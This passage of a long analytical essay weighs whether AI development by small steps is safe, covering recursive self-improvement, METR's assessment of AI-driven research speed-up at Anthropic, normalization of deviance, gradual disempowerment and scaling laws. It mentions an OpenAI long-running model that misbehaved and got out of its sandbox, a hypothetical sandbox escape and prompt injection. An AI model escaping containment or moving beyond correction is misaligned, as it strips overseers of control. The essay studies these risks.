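Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), her review of the book for the magazine Asterisk, argues that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a leap that they never defend. They maintain that humanity gets only one shot at the real test. Collier replies that this is hopeless only if existing AIs are so different from superintelligence that studying them teaches us nothing. If progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, she thinks people will have more than one try. She points out that Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between a village idiot's intellect and Einstein's, but it has spent plenty of time there.

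Yudkowsky told Collier that his arguments do not depend on a fast takeoff. The online supplement likewise says that AI only has to keep getting better until it surpasses us, whether quickly or slowly. In a later comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to her review, Collier accepted that she had made the book's scenario sound too extreme. She still held that it makes sense only with a radical discontinuity between the first AGI and earlier systems.

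Collier is right to object to the book's certainty. To conclude that the first critical try will almost surely fail, one must believe that very little carries over from earlier systems, and a continuous path makes that harder to believe. But continuity only gives developers more tries before the first critical one, which they still have to make. Collier herself agrees that nobody should expect techniques that worked on a 2023 chatbot to work on far more capable and autonomous systems. How well safety lessons carry over is an open question, so disaster is not nearly certain, but developers still face an untested step.

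### MIRI's response to OpenAI

OpenAI's 2025 account of its safety philosophy treated continuous AI progress as a reason to learn by deploying systems. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025), which gives one author's view, not the institute's, objects that a predictable process can still be unmanageable. OpenAI's account expects AI to begin transforming the world within a few years, and expects the future world to differ more from today's than today's does from the 1500s.

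The response's more serious objection is to OpenAI's hope that AI will help solve alignment. Building a model that can do this requires increasing capability, which also moves the company towards a model that could cause a global catastrophe. Nobody knows where either threshold is or how far apart they are. Small steps are an excellent plan if the useful ability comes well before the dangerous one, because the developer can stop in between and use the model to work on alignment. If the dangerous ability comes first, a developer taking small steps will still reach it before the useful one. OpenAI's evidence that the useful ability comes first includes its work on AI-written critiques, published in June 2022. A year later the company wrote that its existing alignment techniques would not scale to superintelligence.

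The response concludes that OpenAI has the burden of proof backwards, because a company that thinks its product could cause human extinction should have to show that it won't. This argument is about who should bear the risk, and it doesn't settle which threshold comes first. Uncertainty about the order is a reason to study existing models as well as a reason not to build the next one.

A developer could also try to stop just short of the line. The line is hard to find, and Yudkowsky objects that stopping would not be enough anyway. In his essay he estimates that within two years of one developer becoming able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. A company that stops at a safe, weak system does not prevent a rival from taking the next step. This objection applies to one company acting alone and is much weaker against a limit that every developer has to obey.

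### Self-improvement as a threshold

The supplement mentions several abilities that might be a missing piece, including long-term memory. The leading candidate for a threshold is recursive self-improvement, because a feedback loop can behave like a chain reaction. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop into parts that researchers can study. A more capable model does more research work, which adds to the total research effort, though perhaps not in proportion, because experiments also need computing power. The extra effort then produces a more capable model.

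Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gain of 10 points on a capability index passes through this loop and produces 8 more points with no added computing power. Those 8 produce 6.4, and so on, until the total gain levels off at 50 points. If the first 10 points had produced 11, each round would be larger than the last, and growth would continue until something outside the loop stopped it. The return per point (0.8 in the first case, 1.1 in the second) plays the same role as k does for neutrons.

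A runaway loop is a different event from people losing the ability to correct an AI. But a fast enough loop could take a company from a model it can correct to one it cannot before the company has finished testing the first model.

Paul Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky applies to this loop. Before anyone has an AI that is excellent at AI research, somebody will have one that is mediocre at it, and then one that is fairly good. These weaker systems will already have sped up the field and made many of the easy improvements, so the excellent one will arrive when progress is already fast and fewer easy gains remain. On this view the return rises gradually, and people will see the acceleration as it builds.

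The first part of this has already happened, since AI is speeding up AI research well before it can do the whole job. But Christiano's point is about how the loop starts, and it puts no limit on how strong the loop becomes. It also doesn't imply that anyone will understand one month's AI systems for doing research before the next month's systems replace them.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on the loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees, and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

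Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR reached the figure. METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch AI capability index and included models that the company had not released. It compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025:

| Measure | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
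| Range across other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

The lower figure for all developers might mean that the data understate Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, perhaps 80 percent, but called that judgment substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Other factors probably contributed in late 2025, when the acceleration began. METR found that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers had seen early signs that it soon might.

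Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR writes that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capability and safety. This lack of outside checking hurts the debate about steps, since Shah and colleagues accept a very fast pace only if the work of checking models keeps up.

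The public part of the data can be read in other ways. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's graph and found that it fits one substantial jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a rise about 1.63 times as steep as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the public models alone could support one jump and no lasting change, but that the internal models rule this out. Both readings include some acceleration, but they differ on whether Anthropic also took one unusually large step.

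Anthropic's reports show how hard it is to say when a company has passed a threshold of this kind. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded 2, and that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

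METR had warned about part of this in the spring, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report. METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but criticised the company for relying on a small staff survey and for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. The size of the speed-up still surprised people who study it professionally. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

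### Whether the loop runs away

A doubling of pace does not show that the loop is close to running away. In the simple model above, a steady outside push from new chips and new staff gives a pace of push/(1 − r), where r is the return per point. If the old pace is 1 and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase to 2, the pace without AI's help would be 1.2 and r would be 0.4, well below 1. But r could rise as AI takes over more kinds of research. At 0.8 the pace would be six times the old one, and at 1 the formula gives no finite pace. This is a rough illustration, since it assumes that the loop has settled and that nothing else has changed.

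Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, draws the more alarming conclusion that Anthropic's researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. If added compute and better algorithms used to contribute equally to effective compute, and compute grows no faster than before, algorithmic progress has to triple in speed for overall progress to double. Algorithmic progress depends on both labour and experiments. If these matter equally, and growth in computing power for experiments has not sped up, tripling algorithmic progress takes about nine times the labour. Cotra gives a range of 4 to 9 times, then raises her estimate to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Staff at Anthropic informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

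If AI already makes researchers ten times as productive and keeps improving, Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound very fast. A naive extrapolation would bring superintelligence within a year. But estimates of how much AI speeds up researchers vary widely. Kwa (2026), a note by Thomas Kwa of METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive, and some colleagues disputed even that. Cotra's calculation is also reassuring in one respect, because if ten times the labour produces only twice the progress, much of the added labour isn't producing progress.

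That loss is the subject of *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026), published eight months before METR's assessment. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, points out that a runaway needs a loop that is closed, amplifies itself, and keeps running without losing efficiency. He expects friction to break all three conditions. AI agents are good at improving one number, such as the loss on a test set, and OpenAI's recent fall in pretraining loss is consistent with this. But a lower loss does not reliably make a model more useful, and getting many ideas to work together, as the best researchers do, is a different skill. Lambert also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's argument that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. Lambert therefore expects rapid progress for a year or more, but progress that will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

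*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* describes the friction involved in building training environments for reinforcement learning. Much recent progress comes from these environments, but an engineer may spend a week building one to fix a single observed failure. Fixing failures one at a time leaves a model's abilities uneven, and that unevenness could last after AI takes over the research. But building these environments is software work, which AI is learning to do.

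METR's result counts against the view that friction would prevent a large speed-up, though Lambert did not go that far. Davidson sees it as clear evidence that better models supply much more research labour than he had expected, but only slight evidence about whether a shortage of computing power will hold that labour back. It counts against the view that extra labour hardly helps without faster growth in compute, but it does not test the view he finds more plausible, that compute limits the speed-up to several times today's pace. Some better algorithms may also work only at larger scales of training, and AI researchers could not find those without bigger training runs. METR saw no significant bottleneck over the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible ones. Davidson concludes that a runaway is more likely than he had thought but "far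 from inevitable".

He also expects progress to become much faster once AI does all the research, even without a runaway feedback loop. A company that allows a fixed number of weeks to test each model would then take larger steps without choosing to, which is one reason some proposals include waiting periods. Friction can give developers more time before the first system that could prevent people from correcting it, but they would still have to build that system without having tested one like it.

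## The case that small steps bring dangers of their own

Critics who make the argument about the first critical try accept that small steps help until a developer reaches it. Other critics think small steps can do harm well before then. People may grow used to risk, or accept a long series of changes that they would have refused all at once. Engineers may also extend a working design until it behaves in a way none of them has seen. All of this can happen while each step, judged by itself, goes well.

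### Growing used to risk

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its seven astronauts. Rubber O-ring seals in its booster rockets had failed in the cold. Engineers had argued against the launch the night before, and they had seen hot gas erode the seals on earlier flights. But each time a flight landed safely, the next launch became easier to approve, as Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the disaster, called this process the normalization of deviance, in which people depart from a safety standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the new standard.

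The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, describes in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* how officials reasoned. On one earlier flight, gas had eroded a seal to a depth of a third of its radius. In an experiment, a seal had failed only when cut to the depth of its full radius, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that the designers had never meant the seals to erode, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong. He found that NASA had relaxed its rules for the main engines in a similar way. It had at first required two sample engines to run without failure for twice as long as the period it wanted to certify. When turbine blades cracked after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, it set the limit for those blades at 1,375 seconds, which left no margin.

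A run of successes is weak evidence that a disaster is very rare. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight, according to Big Think. If the engineers were right, there was still about a 79 percent chance that the first 24 flights would all be safe (0.99²⁴). Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely should have been only 56 percent confident in the managers' figure after those 24 flights.

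Barkett and colleagues see similar conditions in AI companies. Competition pushes the companies to release models quickly, safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide, and the companies write and enforce most of their own safety rules. Each release without a catastrophe lowers the standard of proof for the next. Miles Brundage had the same worry about OpenAI. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) comments on an essay by Johann Rehberger about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text that a model reads. Willison wonders whether anyone will care about the weakness before it causes serious economic damage.

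Smaller steps can let risk build up unnoticed, because they produce more uneventful releases and each model looks much like the last. A company that accepts any model up to 5 percent riskier than its predecessor could, after twenty models, be accepting about 2.7 times the original risk without ever having approved a large increase.

The evidence that this has happened in AI is thin. Barkett and colleagues concede that their observations also fit companies learning under difficult conditions. They suggest checking whether companies revise their safety policies after new safety findings or after moves by competitors, but have not done so. They also note that AI developers discuss these risks far more openly than NASA or Boeing did. OpenAI withdrew its long-running model after seeing it misbehave, and several chief executives called for a slowdown in 2026, which they would not have done if they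 had become fully used to the risk.

### Losing influence without a decisive step

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without a sudden jump in AI capability or any AI plotting to take over. Unlike habituation, which involves people misjudging a risk, the danger it describes could grow even if everyone judged each step correctly from their own point of view.

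Kulveit and colleagues start with why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also need people, which Kulveit and colleagues think may matter more. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy and payments for labour about 60 percent, so businesses depend on human customers and workers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Even a harmful ideology needs enough living followers to spread it.

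If AI takes over the work people do in the economy, government and culture, these systems will depend less on people, and people will have less power to steer them. For example, workers can't put pressure on an employer by striking if it doesn't need them. Kulveit and colleagues point to governments that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens' taxes and can be less responsive to them. AI would also pursue whatever these systems already reward, including things that are bad for people, such as addictive entertainment.

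Competition keeps companies and countries handing control to AI in small steps. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps people in its bureaucracy and army may fall behind its rivals. Each has a good reason to hand over a little more, even if all of them would dislike the final result.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies can spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, and so influence the government and voters who might otherwise have corrected the problem. A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people keep their purchasing power but now rely on a government that no longer depends on them.

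In the mild version of the outcome, people are rich and comfortable but have little say in decisions. In the severe version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people cannot meet their basic needs. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a more violent ending, in which many smaller harms, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and lost trust, weaken society until a modest shock causes it to collapse.

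*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that dependence on AI would permanently disempower people only if they had also lost every realistic way of regaining their influence. That moment could be hard to recognise. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not detect subtle losses of control until they had already ceded authority, and that researchers still lack a formal definition for measuring such losses.

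*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for cases that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgments or personal decisions. Severe cases involving false beliefs were the most common kind, and they occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers could not establish why. Users rated these conversations more favorably than average. That fits the idea that people may welcome each step, but individuals relying too much on a chatbot is very different from a society losing control of its government.

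Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, include only feedback that makes matters worse. People also resist, organise and fight over new technology, and Jedlička expects serious conflict to start before the most advanced AI arrives. The polls in which most Americans say AI is moving too fast give this some support. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that a country whose citizens resist successfully may fall behind one whose citizens don't. But the objection shows that a smooth slide is only one possible course, and probably not the most likely.

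The argument also counts less against small steps than it may seem to, because AI that arrived in one leap could replace people just as thoroughly. The added danger of small steps is that there would be no obvious moment at which people had to decide whether they wanted to be replaced.

### A minor effect that grows with scale

In 1977 the engineers Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker published a study of 143 structural accidents. Brady's *The 30 year failure cycle* explains the pattern they found in several famous bridge failures between 1847 and about 1970. Engineers had built each type of bridge successfully for years and were still following accepted methods. The failures came from "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour", when an effect that was minor in the early bridges became the main one as the design grew.

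Engineers can miss a danger that grows over many small steps. Suppose an effect is 1 percent as large as the ordinary load on a short bridge, and grows relative to that load with the square of the bridge's length. If each new bridge is 10 percent longer than the last, the effect is still only about a tenth of the load on the twelfth new bridge, but exceeds the load by the twenty-fifth.

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State, which opened in July 1940 and collapsed that November, is the best-known case. Wind had destroyed several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, so designers then stiffened the roadway with deep trusses (frameworks of steel or iron) and extra cables. This worked so well that later designers stopped thinking about wind. Engineers then learned from a new theory that a long bridge's own weight provides much of its resistance to traffic loads, and they began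 to use less steel. Structure magazine's *Galloping Gertie, Part 1* traces the change from New York's Williamsburg Bridge of 1903, which had a truss 40 feet deep, to the Manhattan Bridge of 1909, which had one of 25 feet, and the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge of 1939, which had girders only 11 feet deep.

At Tacoma, Leon Moisseiff used girders 8 feet deep for a main span of 2,800 feet, a ratio of 1 to 350. The cables were 39 feet apart, which made the bridge narrower for its length than any before it. His design replaced a more expensive one that had a 25-foot truss. Three engineers reviewed his design without time to check the stresses in the cables and trusses, and reported that they had "full confidence in Mr. Moisseiff".

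Moisseiff's design for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge met every requirement of accepted theory. But several recent bridges had already moved in the wind, and the Tacoma deck rippled even during construction. Moisseiff told the contractors that this was not a problem. Frederick Farquharson, an engineering professor, tested a large model in a wind tunnel and recommended changing the shape of the girders. The bridge authority had ordered the steel for this change when, in a 42-mile-an-hour wind, a band holding one of the main cables slipped and the deck began to twist. *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*, by the state's transport department (WSDOT), explains that the twisting changed the flow of air around the deck, and the air then pushed the deck further in the direction it was already turning. The twists grew until the deck broke.

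OpenAI's long-running model is a close parallel, because persistence hardly mattered to safety until a model had enough of it to get out of the sandbox.

The comparison has limits, however. Sibly and Walker began with structures that had failed, so their study cannot show how often a stretched design holds. In American Scientist (2004), the engineer Henry Petroski recalled guessing that the next type of bridge to fail, in about 2000, would be the cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from cables attached directly to its towers. The cables on many of these bridges did vibrate, but engineers fitted dampers, and no completed cable-stayed bridge had failed catastrophically by the time he wrote. London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge, swayed so much in 2000 that it closed after three days, and engineers then repaired it. In both cases a new effect appeared in a mild form and people corrected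 it, which is what supporters of small steps hope for.

Forgetting also works differently in AI. Sibly and Walker suspected that knowledge was lost between one generation of engineers and the next. AI models succeed each other within months, so the same people usually work on several in a row, but they don't have a century of past failures to learn from. The last step at Tacoma was also a large one, which Moisseiff took with confidence he had gained from smaller steps. According to Brady, the deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the George Washington Bridge, and was less than half as wide relative to its length.

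### Whether a visible leap would be safer

If gradual change dulls people's attention, a sudden leap might restore it. In 1967 a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test for Apollo 1. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* points out that NASA stopped and redesigned its spacecraft even though it was racing the Soviet Union to the moon. A single, clear threshold can also attract attention in advance. Before the first nuclear test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and concluded that it would not. When capability rises a little every month, there is no obvious time to make such a calculation.

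But a shock helps only if people survive it and can work out what happened. Barkett and colleagues warn that after a large enough AI failure, people might be unable to do either. A useful shock can also come without a leap. NASA was testing Apollo in stages when the fire happened, and after Challenger it flew no shuttles for thirty months. A leap that caused no visible harm might frighten governments into regulating AI or persuade them to build their own.

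A leap could also leave competitors too little time to catch up. If ten developers each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one of them will is about 18 percent, so a single developer with the same 2 percent risk looks much safer. However, that developer would have skipped the intermediate systems on which it could have tested its safeguards, and if its risk rose above 18 percent, the advantage would disappear. The advantage would also be temporary unless someone stopped the others from building similar systems later. In the meantime, one company or government would hold enormous power, and everyone else would depend on its competence and good intentions.

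Supporters of small steps can accept that habituation and hidden effects are real and still reject larger steps. Barkett and colleagues recommend that developers produce new safety evidence for each generation of models, whatever happened with the last one. A company should have to justify going ahead, and the people with authority to stop it should not answer to those who want to release the model. The United States government likewise now requires wind-tunnel tests for every bridge built with federal money, however many similar bridges are standing. AI test results would have to meet a fixed standard, because comparing each model with the previous one would allow the slow drift that the tests are meant to catch. Some companies have adopted stopping rules of varying strictness.

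Gradual disempowerment is harder to stop by testing models, because it can happen without any single model failing a test. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's role in society instead, for example by tracking its share of the economy and of major corporate decisions. They also suggest legal limits on what AI may own or decide. But they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, since companies would profit from evading them and countries from not adopting them, and nobody yet knows at what level the loss of influence becomes irreversible. A large leap in capability would solve none of these problems. It would make the same replacement of people possible and give voters, unions and courts less time to respond while they still had influence.

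## Whether capability grows smoothly with scale

Shah and colleagues' plan for safe development depends on capability growing smoothly enough for developers to prepare for the next few models. Pretraining loss does fall smoothly when a developer increases scale and changes nothing else. But people worry about what a model can do, which is only loosely related to its loss.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of small training runs, that predicts the loss of a larger one. *Scaling Laws*, an online chapter, describes the relationship between scale and loss as remarkably smooth over many orders of magnitude. Developers trust scaling laws enough to commit a year of computing time based on their predictions.

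Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published one of the best-known versions in 2022, together with the Chinchilla model:

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The two fractions shrink as the model and its training text grow. The 1.69 stays constant because part of any text is unpredictable, even to a perfect predictor. For Chinchilla, the formula gives about 1.94. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so a developer can double it by raising both by 41 percent.

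| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Cut in the part above 1.69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | |
| 2-fold | 99 billion | 2.0 trillion | 1.912 | 10% |
| 4-fold | 140 billion | 2.8 trillion | 1.890 | 19% |
| 100-fold | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.814 | 50% |

Researchers who later refitted the data got somewhat different constants, so the third decimal place means little. The pattern of diminishing returns is more reliable. Each doubling removes roughly the same fraction of the remaining avoidable loss, so each reduction is smaller than the last. A developer who quadrupled compute every year would reduce the loss by 0.046 in the first year, 0.038 in the second and 0.030 in the third.

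The formula for predicted loss has no term for step size, so a hundredfold increase in scale, which used to separate whole-number generations of GPT, gives the same predicted loss as a series of doublings that reaches the same scale. But that series takes between six and seven doublings, and the developer can compare the prediction with the result after each one.

These predictions can be very accurate. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code using models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute, according to its 2023 technical report. But each fit applies to one training recipe. A new network design or better training text changes the constants, and the formula does not cover reinforcement learning.

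### How smooth improvement can look sudden

Suppose a task requires 30 correct tokens in a row, and a single wrong one spoils the answer. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, then

chance of success = p³⁰

At 80 percent accuracy per token, the model succeeds about once in 800 attempts. At 90 percent it succeeds 4 percent of the time, at 95 percent 21 percent, and at 99 percent 74 percent. Someone who scored only complete answers would see a long run of failures and then a rapid rise, even though per-token accuracy had improved steadily.

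If a task requires every token to be correct and errors are independent, a model with 99 percent accuracy per token completes a 300-token task only 5 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent accuracy, it succeeds 74 percent of the time. Longer tasks need higher accuracy before success rises, so as errors become rarer, one ability after another seems to switch on, with the longest tasks last. Real models don't fit these assumptions exactly, since they can notice and correct mistakes, and many wrong tokens do no harm. The arithmetic shows only that a sudden rise in success doesn't require a sudden change in the model.

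### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They plotted published scores from several model families on particular tasks against training compute. On simple arithmetic problems, such as adding three-digit numbers, the smaller GPT-3 models scored close to zero. The version with 13 billion parameters, trained with about 2 × 10²² operations, did clearly better. Someone extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would have expected the larger one to fail too.

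Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University argued in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring. They ran GPT-3 models on similar arithmetic problems and scored the same answers in two ways. The ability appeared suddenly when they gave credit only for completely correct answers, but improved smoothly when they counted the wrong tokens in each answer. They also found that more than 92 percent of the apparent emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, occurred under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. In a final experiment, they made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough score.

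Wei's team had already warned that exact-match scoring could disguise steady gains, so the two papers conflict less than their reputations suggest. Schaeffer's result helps forecasters, because partial credit can reveal an ability while it is still developing. For safety, however, the strict score is often the one that matters. A model that completes 90 percent of an escape from its sandbox is still contained. The real-world effect can therefore be abrupt even when a finer measurement would have shown gradual progress toward it.

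The finer measurement also has to exist before the ability appears. Schaeffer and his colleagues knew which abilities to examine because other people had already reported them. Partial credit also does not remove every threshold. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) found that on some tests, models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell below a certain value, even under smooth scoring rules.

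### Forecasting abilities before training

Later work has turned from whether emergence is real to how well developers can predict a score in advance. Researchers have used much smaller models to predict how models with 7 and 13 billion parameters would perform on eight standard tests. Their predictions were within 2 percentage points on four tests and missed by an average of 6.9 points on the other four, where scores fluctuated even between neighbouring stages of the same training run.

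Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, are harder to forecast. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compared two approaches. One predicts a test score directly from training compute or release date. The other first predicts a general measure of ability, then uses that to predict the test score. The paper used the second approach to forecast that the best agents would solve 87 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by the start of 2026. GPT-5 had reached 74.9 percent by August 2025, so the forecast was roughly right. But it only covered progress over time on an existing test, and did not help predict abilities that nobody had thought to test.

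Loss predicts average ability fairly well once a model exists. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. A linear formula using only the loss after pretraining and the release date accounted for 90 percent of the variation in their scores on Epoch AI's capability index. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open-weight models were improving overall. Even a perfect forecast of loss will therefore miss improvements made after pretraining. Kaplan likewise thinks loss is a good way to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but not after reinforcement learning.

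### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI's publication of its loss record in November 2026 gave outsiders a rare chance to look for jumps in a leading company's pretraining. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. Since the loss is an average of logarithms, raising e to the power of minus the loss converts it into a typical probability for the correct next token (strictly, a geometric average):

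| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major mathematical results | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | about 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% |

Small gains per token compound over a passage. A fall of 0.15 in the loss, which corresponds to the increase from 40 to 47 percent, makes the model assign about 90 times as much probability to a typical 30-token stretch of code (e^(30 × 0.15) ≈ 90). This helps explain how such a small increase could separate a chatbot that makes mistakes in school algebra from a system that advances research mathematics. Post-training also improved a great deal between the two models, so the lower loss explains only part of the difference.

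Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's record of 13 models, leaving out an internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A drop of 0.1 would take about four and a half years at the old rate and about eight months at the new one. The new rate is about seven times the old one, but other ways of fitting the trend give anything from four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

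The loss has fallen slowly on average, but unevenly. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 it fell by 0.08, as much as the average rate would produce in more than three and a half years. Then it hardly changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 was little better at prediction than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from post-training and from models that reason at length. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and the loss had a second large fall, also faster than the average rate.

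The measurement could explain some of this. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes that the graph may not correct for this. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, which would make the plateau look flatter than it was. The philosopher Toby Ord suggests that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Recent models train on more code than older ones, so a test on code could make them look better than they are. OpenAI also acknowledges that its sample is small. Ivanov's results weaken the objection about code, because his conclusions hardly changed when he measured loss on web pages instead, although he studied different models. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is possible but unlikely.

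Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December 2026. Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling during OpenAI's plateau. The companies used different text, so their loss levels aren't directly comparable.

### Why the loss fell faster

A scaling law would have suggested a slowdown, since each doubling of compute reduces loss by less than the one before. In the formula, how fast loss falls depends on how many times a year the developer doubles compute. To make loss fall seven times as fast, a company that had been doubling compute once a year would need at least seven doublings a year, a 128-fold annual increase, and no company can buy chips at that rate for long.

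That does not mean the scaling law failed, because the law relates loss to scale and OpenAI's graph plots loss against time. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) asks for the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis, which OpenAI has not published. That graph would show whether OpenAI moved quickly along an old curve or found a new one with lower loss for the same compute.

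gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, proposes an unexciting explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, solved the problem in early 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing power in quick succession. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, in similar terms, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. This fits the plateau well. It also makes a prediction, because the loss should return to a slower fall once OpenAI has used up its backlog. If AI's own contribution to research is the main cause, the fast rate should continue or increase. Less than a year of data cannot separate the two.

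METR's suggested explanation would also account for why neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's similar one shows a break in early 2026 to match the break in loss. Techkoll reports that on 5 December three METR researchers proposed that models differ not only in prediction but also in how effectively they use a long output to work towards an answer. Gains in this second ability raise test scores even if the loss stays the same, and the balance between the two abilities has shifted over time in OpenAI's models. If OpenAI's 2024 and 2025 models improved mainly in using long outputs and its 2026 models improved more in prediction, test scores could have risen steadily even though neither ability did. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis, in a note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. The hypothesis agrees with Mowshowitz's account of the plateau.

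### Average scores and the length of tasks

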